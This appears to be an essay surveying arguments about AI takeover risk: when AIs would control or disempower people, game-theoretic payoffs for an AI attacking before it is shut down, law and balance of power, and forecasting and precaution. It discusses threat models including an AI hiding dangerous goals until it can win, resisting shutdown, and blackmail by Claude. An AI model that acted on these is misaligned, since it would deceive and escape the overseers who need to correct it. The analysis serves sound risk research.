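| An AI takes most of the land and energy but never tells anyone what to do | Little | Severe | Yes |
| An AI forbids people to build rival AIs and otherwise leaves them alone | In one area | Little | Partial |

Bales argues that an AI has reason to control people only if its abilities fall within a "Goldilocks zone". A weak AI couldn't control them, and a very strong one would have little use for their labour and little to fear from their anger. But people too weak to threaten a very strong AI themselves might still build another AI that could. The first AI would lose this reason for control only if it were so far ahead that no rival could catch up.

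Leaving the zone doesn't make people safe either, since an AI can disempower them without controlling them. The sociologist Heinrich Popitz, whom Bales quotes, observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons a forest changes the conditions in which other people have to live. An AI that reshaped the planet for its own projects could incapacitate people in the same way. But gaining this kind of power doesn't always leave other people with less. Someone who invents a better mining technique, for example, may leave everyone with more metal. The risk is greatest when resources are scarce, or when taking them from people is easier than producing more.

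Extinction would almost certainly end humanity's influence, and losing influence would make extinction more likely. The people who now make many important decisions want humanity to continue, and AIs that replaced them might not. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise warn that losing control of humanity's future to much more intelligent agents could endanger its survival.

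People might also survive in lasting misery. Kate Vredenburgh suggests that competition with AIs could leave people with unacceptably low wellbeing over the long term. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if AIs wanted resources enough to reduce people to subsistence, they would probably want the rest as well, and people would die out. That is plausible for a completely indifferent AI. But the AI that loses a point for every person it kills would stop at subsistence, because its slight concern for people gives it a reason to keep them alive and hardly any reason to give them more than they need to live.

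Even a benevolent AI might not leave people in charge. An AI with excellent values that took over because it could run things better might give everyone a long and happy life, but people would have no way to overrule it. Carlsmith doesn't think handing the world to a benevolent AI dictator is clearly ideal, and would prefer AIs that help people make their own decisions.

Humanity could also lose control without any takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how AIs might gradually replace human labour and thought across the economy, culture and the state. As institutions came to depend less on people, voting and consumer choice would have less effect on them. Bales argues that AIs with narrow goals might each use a small amount of power over people in their own area, and together have the same effect as a single AI pursuing control on a large scale. None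 of these AIs would need an open-ended goal or have to decide whether a takeover was worth the risk.

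## Why are unpredictable people not feared in the same way?

Nobody can forecast what a baby will want as an adult. Parents who hope for a doctor may raise a monk or a comedian, and nobody knows what people will care about in 2500. Erich Grunewald, discussing Hanson's book review *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, lists poetry, monasticism and sport as pursuits that would have been essentially impossible to predict from natural selection. Grunewald thinks this supports the view that a mind's origins reveal little about what it ends up wanting. But these examples also show that a preference can be impossible to foresee without threatening anyone.

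People don't know what their children or distant descendants will want, but few conclude from this that their descendants will be killers. If an unpredictable AI is more alarming than an unpredictable child, the reason must be something other than unpredictability.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Hanson objects in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that the book's reasoning applies to any descendants who change, not just AIs. He divides future creatures into a small "us" and a big "them". Selection or training will change them, so we can't predict what they will want, and they will be much more powerful than we are. By the book's logic, they will kill us, so we must prevent them from existing. Hardly anyone would accept this about future humans, so Hanson concludes that the argument proves too much.

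Part of Hanson's objection rests on an uncharitable reading of the book. He summarizes it as claiming that training tells you "little" about what a mind will later want, but then attacks the claim that one can predict nothing at all. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, replies that the book never made this stronger claim. His correction is fair but doesn't fully answer the objection, because people also know rather little about what their descendants will want.

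Some people told Hanson that AIs differ from other descendants because they might change faster. He answers that culture also changes people's values fairly fast, and that he doesn't see why clock time should matter compared with how much the creatures experience. Experience is a reasonable measure of how far a mind drifts over its own history, but clock time matters to anyone who has to respond to the drift. At ten thousand times human speed, the rate MIRI asks readers to imagine, an AI would live through about 27 years in a day, and people would have only that day to notice that it had changed.

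The people of 2500 can't kill anyone alive now, however strange their values, but a mature AI might exist while the people who built it are still alive. Children also live alongside their parents, but they take about twenty years to grow up and never become vastly more capable than everyone else.

Others told Hanson that human desires are much less pliable than an AI's. He sees less of a difference, because culture makes people quite pliable. Whole societies have approved of slavery, human sacrifice and wars of conquest, which supports his view. But in these cases people's values allowed the strong to kill or enslave the weak, so the examples don't make unpredictable AIs look any safer.

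A commenter on Hanson's review, apparently Yudkowsky or Soares since someone answering refers to "your book", gives a different reply. The commenter points out that most ways of putting iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to an engine's blueprint will wreck it, but knowledgeable engineers can change the blueprint and keep the engine working. In the same way, the commenter argues, good things will last if beings who enjoy life deliberately create others who do.

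This explains how someone can fear one kind of change without fearing all change. It is less clear that changes to AI are random and changes to human culture are informed. AI developers choose their training data, measure the results and try again, even though they often can't tell beforehand which method will work. Religions and tastes, by contrast, have drifted for thousands of years with nobody directing them, and people still love their children. Either something keeps human values from drifting too far, or something restrains people whose values have drifted. Hanson suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares favour the first explanation and regard culture as a minor influence compared with DNA.

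### How much does human nature guarantee?

A parent who can't predict a child's career can still predict that the child will want food, company and some respect, and will probably love somebody. Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, lists similarities among humans that don't extend to AIs: bodies, genes, the basic design of the mind, and the way a culture brings people up. Human preferences are therefore more predictable than they look, because although the details vary enormously, the core is well known.

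Carlsmith doubts that these similarities settle the matter, because the argument for value fragility seems to apply to humans too. According to that argument, two sets of values can agree in every ordinary case and still lead to opposite extremes. Carlsmith borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city center and end on opposite sides of the map. For example, classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, might give to the same charities as negative utilitarians, who want above all to prevent suffering. With unlimited power, the classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty.

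Selfishness can also make people with identical human natures into opponents, as when Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally.

Taken to its limit, the fragility argument would make it unsafe to trust anyone else with the future, or even oneself after reading a persuasive book. Carlsmith rejects that conclusion and thinks many humans would do much better than an AI obsessed with paperclips. But he says the idea that human values would converge if everyone reflected on them is an empirical hypothesis that still needs a defence. Anyone who would trust a wide range of people with enormous power has to believe that values can differ considerably without ruining the future. They should then allow AIs the same latitude, at least where the differences are of a similar size.

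A mature AI that grew out of a language model would inherit something from us. Human text gives a model human concepts and many examples of people being decent to each other, which makes the AI's preferences less mysterious than those of a mind picked at random. A comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* describes Hanson as expecting AIs to start out somewhat human-like and to keep many of our traits even after they have become very strange.

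However, AIs inherit only part of human nature from text. Text contains cruelty as well as kindness, and Anthropic's researchers suspect that Claude learned to blackmail people partly from stories about AIs. An AI also learns about hunger, shame and affection from text, but it has no body and lacks the evolved social instincts that children have before anyone teaches them manners. Shared human nature is therefore a good reason to worry less about children than about AIs, but it gives only modest reassurance about AIs.

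It isn't complete reassurance about people either. Some people care very little about others, and their neighbours need some other protection from them.

### Law instead of values

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), Hanson described asking a class of law and economics students what sort of future robots they would want. Most wanted weak, stupid, short-lived ones without independent values. Two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that it was very important for robots to have the right values. Hanson thought the experts had overlooked a larger point. He argued that people who have to move to another country look for people they know and like, cheap goods, and protection from theft and violence, rather than consulting a survey of the inhabitants' values.

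On this view, as long as robots are roughly as capable as people, we should want them to be productive partners who obey the law. Once they are vastly more capable, we would be like retired people abroad, with few skills to sell but property we need others to respect. Hanson thinks we could prosper for a long time in such a world if the robots used the same law with us as among themselves.

Law lets people deal with each other without knowing each other's preferences. A court can enforce a contract without finding out what either side wants the money for, and a shopkeeper can serve a hundred strangers a day without knowing what they value. But this depends on the customers expecting that robbing the shop would go badly for them, and a powerful AI might not expect breaking the law to go badly for it.

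Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to work out when an AI would have reason to keep the peace. At present an AI is its owner's property, and a company has every reason to shut down or retrain one whose goals differ from the company's. The AI then has a reason to resist, and both sides have a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein give illustrative payoffs:

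| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and people are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have been better off at peace. Threatening to punish the AI does little to change its choice, because it already expects to be shut down.

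Salib and Goldstein propose addressing the problem by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. A peace treaty wouldn't work, because a side that broke it and won would leave no court to enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each completed deal is worth only 3 to each side, but they can keep making deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got from a successful surprise attack.

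Agents with very different goals could therefore have good reason to cooperate, but this depends on their patience. If an AI valued each successive deal just 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000 to it, and a surprise attack would be worth more. The exact payoffs are arbitrary, as Salib and Goldstein say, but any fixed prize for attacking will tempt a sufficiently impatient AI.

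The model also treats the spoils of war as a fixed sum, although an AI that won could keep producing things with whatever it had captured. It would lose only what people would have contributed, minus what they would have used. Even with trade, each side should still attack if it expects the other to, so peace requires trust as well as gains from trade.

### When one side is far stronger

Salib and Goldstein restrict their proposal to AIs of moderate power, which they define broadly. They concede that an AI would have no reason to cooperate if it could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from human labour. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to be in that position, with weapons that killed people before they could retaliate or destroy their own resources, and that left everything valuable intact.

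The AI would also have to be so productive that it had no use for human help. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can service a computer in six minutes and a person needs an hour, but the AI could earn 100 dollars in those six minutes by doing research. It gains by paying a person anything less than 100 dollars to do the job. However, the trade is no longer worthwhile for the AI if it could earn more from the land and energy that keep the person alive than it saves by hiring them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this exception, and suggest that a powerful AI might relieve an energy shortage by inventing fusion reactors.

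*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay by someone who at first doubted Hanson's view and later moved somewhat towards it, sets out a simple test. At first glance, an AI with the power to take someone's property would do so if

value of the property − cost of taking it > value of what its owner would produce with it.

If a piece of land is worth 100 to the AI, seizing it costs 60, and the owner would produce goods worth 50, the AI does better to leave it alone. If the cost falls to 10, it does better to take the land. Greater ability tends to favor seizure, because it lowers the cost and lets the AI do more with the land.

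Superior strength also reduces what people could get by bargaining. Salib and Goldstein consider a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Fighting is worth an average of 40 per cent of the original total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. Now suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1 per cent. Fighting is then worth about 98 per cent to the AI, so it has no reason to accept a deal that leaves people more than about 2 per cent. Two per cent of a very rich civilisation could still fund the retirement Hanson has in mind, but if the AI kept getting stronger, it would have less and less reason to honour the deal.

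Strong AIs might still want property law to keep the peace among themselves, and Hanson hopes that the same law would cover us. But many human societies have had effective courts for citizens and no protection for slaves. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming, which is legal and common although the animals can suffer, as a reason to doubt that people would make sacrifices out of kindness to give AIs rights. It is an equally good reason to doubt that much stronger AIs would extend their law to us. A comment on *Varieties of Doom* suggests that ordinary people gained their present standing because they became economically and militarily valuable, and that full automation is reversing those incentives.

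People might still be useful to a superintelligence for a while. A reader of *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, another of Mowshowitz's posts, points out that the AI's hardware would wear out, and that replacing it depends on a vast supply chain and the knowledge of millions of people. The reader thinks killing them all would be insane but expects the AI could easily control them, so this dependence would protect people's lives much better than their freedom.

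The remaining safeguard is a balance of power, in which several AIs check one another as rival governments and companies do. One commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* says the law must prevent anyone from centralising power, which might be possible if there were many AIs competing with each other. Tarsney's results also support a balance of power. If we don't know an AI's goals, we can predict that it will seek power much more reliably when near-absolute power is within its reach than when many powers compete.

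But Mowshowitz relays Max Harms's warning that having several similarly powerful AIs is more dangerous by default, because it leaves less margin for error and less opportunity to invest in safety. Both views could be right, since competition can restrain finished AIs while encouraging their makers to be careless. A balance among AIs also doesn't automatically protect people. Salib and Goldstein warn that if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself, contract and property rights might no longer give it enough reason to remain peaceful.

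They would therefore combine rights with limits on power. The law could forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight, and people could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if a war began. Losing those chips would hurt AIs far more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. People can take these measures without knowing much about what an AI wants, but they must do so while they can still enforce them.

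Maarten Boudry, quoted in the discussion of *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, suggests a test of who is in charge. An animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this test, today's AIs are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop and release. A mature AI that copied itself and designed its own successors would be feral, even if it seemed friendly.

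## What should someone conclude who cannot predict an AI's preferences?

Limits on an AI's power can work even if nobody knows what it wants, but they take money and time and reduce freedom. To decide how much of that burden to accept, people need some idea of how likely a catastrophe is. Some people reason that it will be fine because nobody can know, and others predict disaster for the same reason.

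### Nobody can know, so it will be fine

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that nobody at the start of the printing press or the fossil-fuel era had any real idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. Cowen's answer to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. Cowen thinks people who argue about the subject become gloomier because destroying is easier than creating, which makes it easier to describe how everything might end than how a changed world would work.

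Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution. The fallacy is to conclude that something will be fine because we have no idea how it will go. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what it would do, and few people would conclude from this that they were safe.

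History gives conflicting estimates of the risk, depending on which events we count. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed everyone, which might seem reassuring. But Alexander points out that one could instead count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent. Someone might also list a hundred things the aliens could do, only one of which is killing us, and put the risk at 1 per cent. That estimate would fall if we added more items to the list, even though the ship would be no less dangerous.

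Cowen is right that every specific scenario is unlikely, but extinction could happen in many different ways. Any particular date and cause of death is unlikely for a woman of 98, yet she will probably die within a few years. To estimate the risk from AI, one has to add up the probabilities of all the ways it could end badly and compare the total with that for all the ways it could end well.

Alexander's summary is a little unfair to Cowen, who supports research on alignment and has funded some of it. Cowen favors going ahead largely because he thinks the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, and that if Americans wait, they may get a Chinese version of the alignment problem instead. That is a serious argument about the risks of caution, but it is also a forecast. If nobody can predict what AI will do to the world, it is hard to see how anyone can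 predict what giving up AI would do.

### Nobody can know, so it will be a disaster

A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* remarked that radical uncertainty about AI's safety should make optimists more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic. Yudkowsky and Soares combine uncertainty with premises about resources and power. But someone who agrees with them that an AI's preferences are unpredictable may feel they have already conceded most of the argument.

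They have conceded very little. Even if a mature AI's preferences are completely unpredictable, the chance of catastrophe is still the product of three other probabilities:

| Goals conflict with human needs | AI acts on the conflict | AI succeeds | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

These inputs are invented, so the results are not estimates. The preferences are assumed to be unpredictable in all three rows, yet the risk in the top row is about ninety times the risk in the bottom one. Choosing between the rows requires knowing such things as whether the AI's goals are open-ended and how strong its rivals are.

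Most people who try this exercise are also unsure of their inputs. In the contest essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates warns that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 per cent.

An average risk can mislead. Suppose each of the three probabilities is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, independently of the others. The average risk is then 12.5 per cent, but there is a seven-in-eight chance that the actual risk is about 8 per cent or lower. So a person could consistently believe that we probably live in a fairly safe world and that the average risk is alarming. Someone who had to decide today should go by the average, because they don't know which world they are in. The spread shows how much they could gain by finding out before they decide.

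The inputs may also rise and fall together, since an AI that could easily take over has more reason to try. If there is an equal chance that all three are 0.9 or all three are 0.1, the average risk is about 37 per cent.

### Does ignorance come with a number?

Alexander thinks that if you have no idea whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", you should put the probability at 50 per cent, and that if you give any other figure, you are no longer relying on ignorance alone. Alexander's own estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI is 33 per cent, which comes from thinking about the question at length.

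But the 50 per cent rule is the principle of indifference again. It gives a 50 per cent chance that the starship's crew are mainly missionaries, the same chance that they are mainly scientists and the same chance that they are mainly traders, which adds up to 150 per cent. So we can't get a probability of catastrophe from pure ignorance.

Another response is to give a range instead of a single number. Someone might say that the chance is between 1 and 70 per cent, and that nothing they know narrows it further. Philosophers call this an imprecise probability. It still expresses an opinion, because it rules out figures below 1 and above 70 per cent.

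Critics of this attitude reply with a hypothetical bet. You are watching another world that is about to build a superintelligence and can't affect you. You get a billion dollars if its people survive, and you pay one cent if they don't. Refusing would be absurd, and the critics say that anyone who accepts has revealed a probability after all.

Accepting the billion-dollar bet shows only that a person thinks the chance of survival is greater than about one in a hundred billion, so they don't need a precise figure in mind. If their estimate ranges from 1 to 70 per cent, the bet is clearly good, but a bet at even odds is good at one end of the range and bad at the other.

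An imprecise estimate can lead someone to miss a guaranteed profit, though. Suppose one bet pays $1.10 if there is a catastrophe and loses a dollar if there isn't, and a second pays $1.10 if there isn't one and loses a dollar if there is. Someone with the wide range might refuse each bet, because each has an expected loss at one end of the range. Yet taking both guarantees a profit of ten cents. They can avoid this mistake by considering the bets together, so it isn't a decisive objection to having a range.

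Governments face a harder problem because they can't avoid choosing. They either let companies build more powerful AI or slow them down, and they can't decide which to do from a range of 1 to 70 per cent alone. They could choose the option whose worst case is least bad. That often favours caution, but they would have to defend this attitude to risk, since being ignorant doesn't commit them to it. It also doesn't favour slowing down if doing so might increase the danger.

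### Are the numbers good enough for governments?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid, although nobody has seen one hit, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Forecasters of extinction by AI have neither a record of similar events nor a reliable theory, so they have to guess.

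Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a tournament in late 2022, AI experts and experienced forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the forecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The 75th-percentile estimate among the AI experts was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile estimate among the forecasters.

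Normally one could compare forecasters by their track records, but this doesn't work for very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except for never going below 1 per cent. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Even so, with a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which forecaster was better.

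Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, disagrees in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. He thinks probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy because they let people hold forecasters accountable for predictions about AI progress and complement other tools such as scenario planning. The first benefit is real but doesn't extend to extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting nearer milestones, such as how AI affects jobs. But even guessed probabilities can help people locate a disagreement. Two people who fill in the table above differently can see which step they disagree about, which they may not discover by calling the risk "distant" or "serious".

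The objection to unreliable numbers applies to forecasts about the danger of restricting AI as well as the danger of AI itself. In the 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say more cautiously that limiting who can obtain powerful AI might make catastrophic risks worse.

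*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that unpredictability makes AI a more serious challenge rather than a safe technology, because governments will have to react quickly to effects that nobody foresaw instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction".

### What caution requires

A person can reasonably buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Similarly, a precaution against AI can be worthwhile even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Let p be the chance of catastrophe, L the size of the loss, r the share of the risk that the precaution removes, and C its cost. On a simple cost-benefit test, the precaution is worth taking if

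r × p × L > C.

Suppose a programme of testing removes a tenth of the risk and costs a thousandth of what a catastrophe would destroy. It is worth doing if p is above 1 per cent. A long worldwide halt that removed the same share of the risk but cost a twentieth of the loss would be worth it only if p were above 50 per cent. On the table's invented figures, both measures are worthwhile in the top row, only the testing is in the middle row, and neither is in the bottom row, although the testing would be at half the price. People who disagree greatly about the risk can therefore agree on cheap precautions, but whether expensive ones are worthwhile depends on a forecast that nobody can make well.

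Narayanan and Kapoor worry that calculations like this will have the same problem as Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any risk above zero justifies any precaution. This is a fair objection to using infinite losses, but not to the method itself. With a finite loss, the same calculation comes out against the worldwide halt in two of the three rows.

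The sum also leaves out what people might learn by waiting. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. *AI as Normal Technology* treats catastrophic misalignment as the same kind of risk, one that might turn out to be zero and that research could clarify. If so, people have good reason to do the research before giving an AI powers they couldn't take back. A delay that proves unnecessary would harm people, such as patients who die before an AI finds a cure, but unlike extinction, it would leave humanity able to go ahead later.

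It also takes a weaker claim about AI to justify caution than to justify a forecast of doom. Tarsney argues that if agents tend to seek power by default, and developers find that tendency hard to remove, we shouldn't be extremely confident that they have removed it from a new agent before its release. Tarsney is unsure whether removing it will be hard. But someone who is unsure has a reason to test an AI thoroughly and limit what it can do, though not yet a reason to predict that it will kill everyone.

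*Radical Optionality* applies similar reasoning to governments. It argues that they should keep their options open and build the capacity to respond, because nobody knows what very advanced AI will be able to do or what benefits and risks it will bring. This makes sense for measures that governments can later drop, but some precautions are also hard to reverse. At a conference in November 2026, the entrepreneur Max Hodak responded to AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's call for a pause by saying that a ban on training AI would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). If Hodak is right about what enforcement would take, a ban meant to prevent a lasting loss of freedom could cause one.

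### Who has to make the case?

When evidence is thin, the conclusion depends heavily on which side has to prove its case. According to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen thinks the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom because of a risk that is far from certain. Alexander objects to assuming something is safe until shown otherwise. He recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans. Nobody had studied the question, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

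Narayanan and Kapoor give a political reason for putting the burden of proof on people who worry about AI risk. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone who argues for restrictions by citing a high estimate of the risk therefore has to justify that estimate, while opponents of the restrictions don't have to justify a low one.

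*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) proposes a sliding scale for justifying government measures. A measure needs a stronger justification if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or if it bypasses normal democratic procedures. The paper doesn't rule out precaution but gives examples of governments going too far. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that it would help criminals, and encryption later made online banking possible.

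They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Ways to build it include paying experts to find security holes in software and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whatever happens with AI, so adopting them requires little agreement about the risk. But the 2026 essay is mainly about people misusing AI. Better defenses for hospitals and power grids would also hinder a misaligned AI of moderate ability, but there is much less reason to expect them to stop a mature one.

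The sliding scale is a good idea, but it should apply to companies as well as governments. A company that builds a system which might escape human control imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. If a proposed law needs more justification when it is costly and hard to reverse, so does the decision to give an AI wide and irrevocable power. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to accepting this when they say a system would have to perform reliably in less critical work before anyone let it make consequential decisions, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system.

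### Many tries or one?

The last big dispute about caution is whether such a record of good work would be enough. Engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by building them, watching them fail and fixing what went wrong. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method won't work for superintelligence. They say people can test their ideas on an AI before it can overpower humanity, but after that the ideas have to work the first time, because nobody will survive to correct a mistake.

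Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They compare future AIs to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which AIs can resist control only in some circumstances and people can observe and correct problems. They say the same would be true if people used genetic engineering to make each generation of their descendants slightly more intelligent. They also point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

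*AI as Normal Technology* adds that the crudest failures would show up early. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

This argument is convincing about literal-minded robots and about faults that people can see. But however gradual the progress, some AI will be the first that could take over, so people still face a first try. Gradual progress gives them practice, which helps only if AIs with dangerous goals reveal them before they can succeed. Some probably would, because an AI that gains little from peace has reason to attempt a takeover even when success is unlikely. It would probably fail and give people a warning. But an AI that expects its chances to improve has reason to wait, and while it waited,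 its record would look like that of a harmless AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that people have an advantage because they can examine an AI's internals and set up several layers of defence. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project disputes their view that control is enough without alignment. Controls seem most useful in the middle stage, when they can stop an attempted takeover and the attempt can serve as a warning. They are least dependable against the mature AI that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

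A slower pace also allows more useful tries, because developers have to notice, understand and fix a fault before they build something much more capable. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he believes people can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would support resuming development, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.
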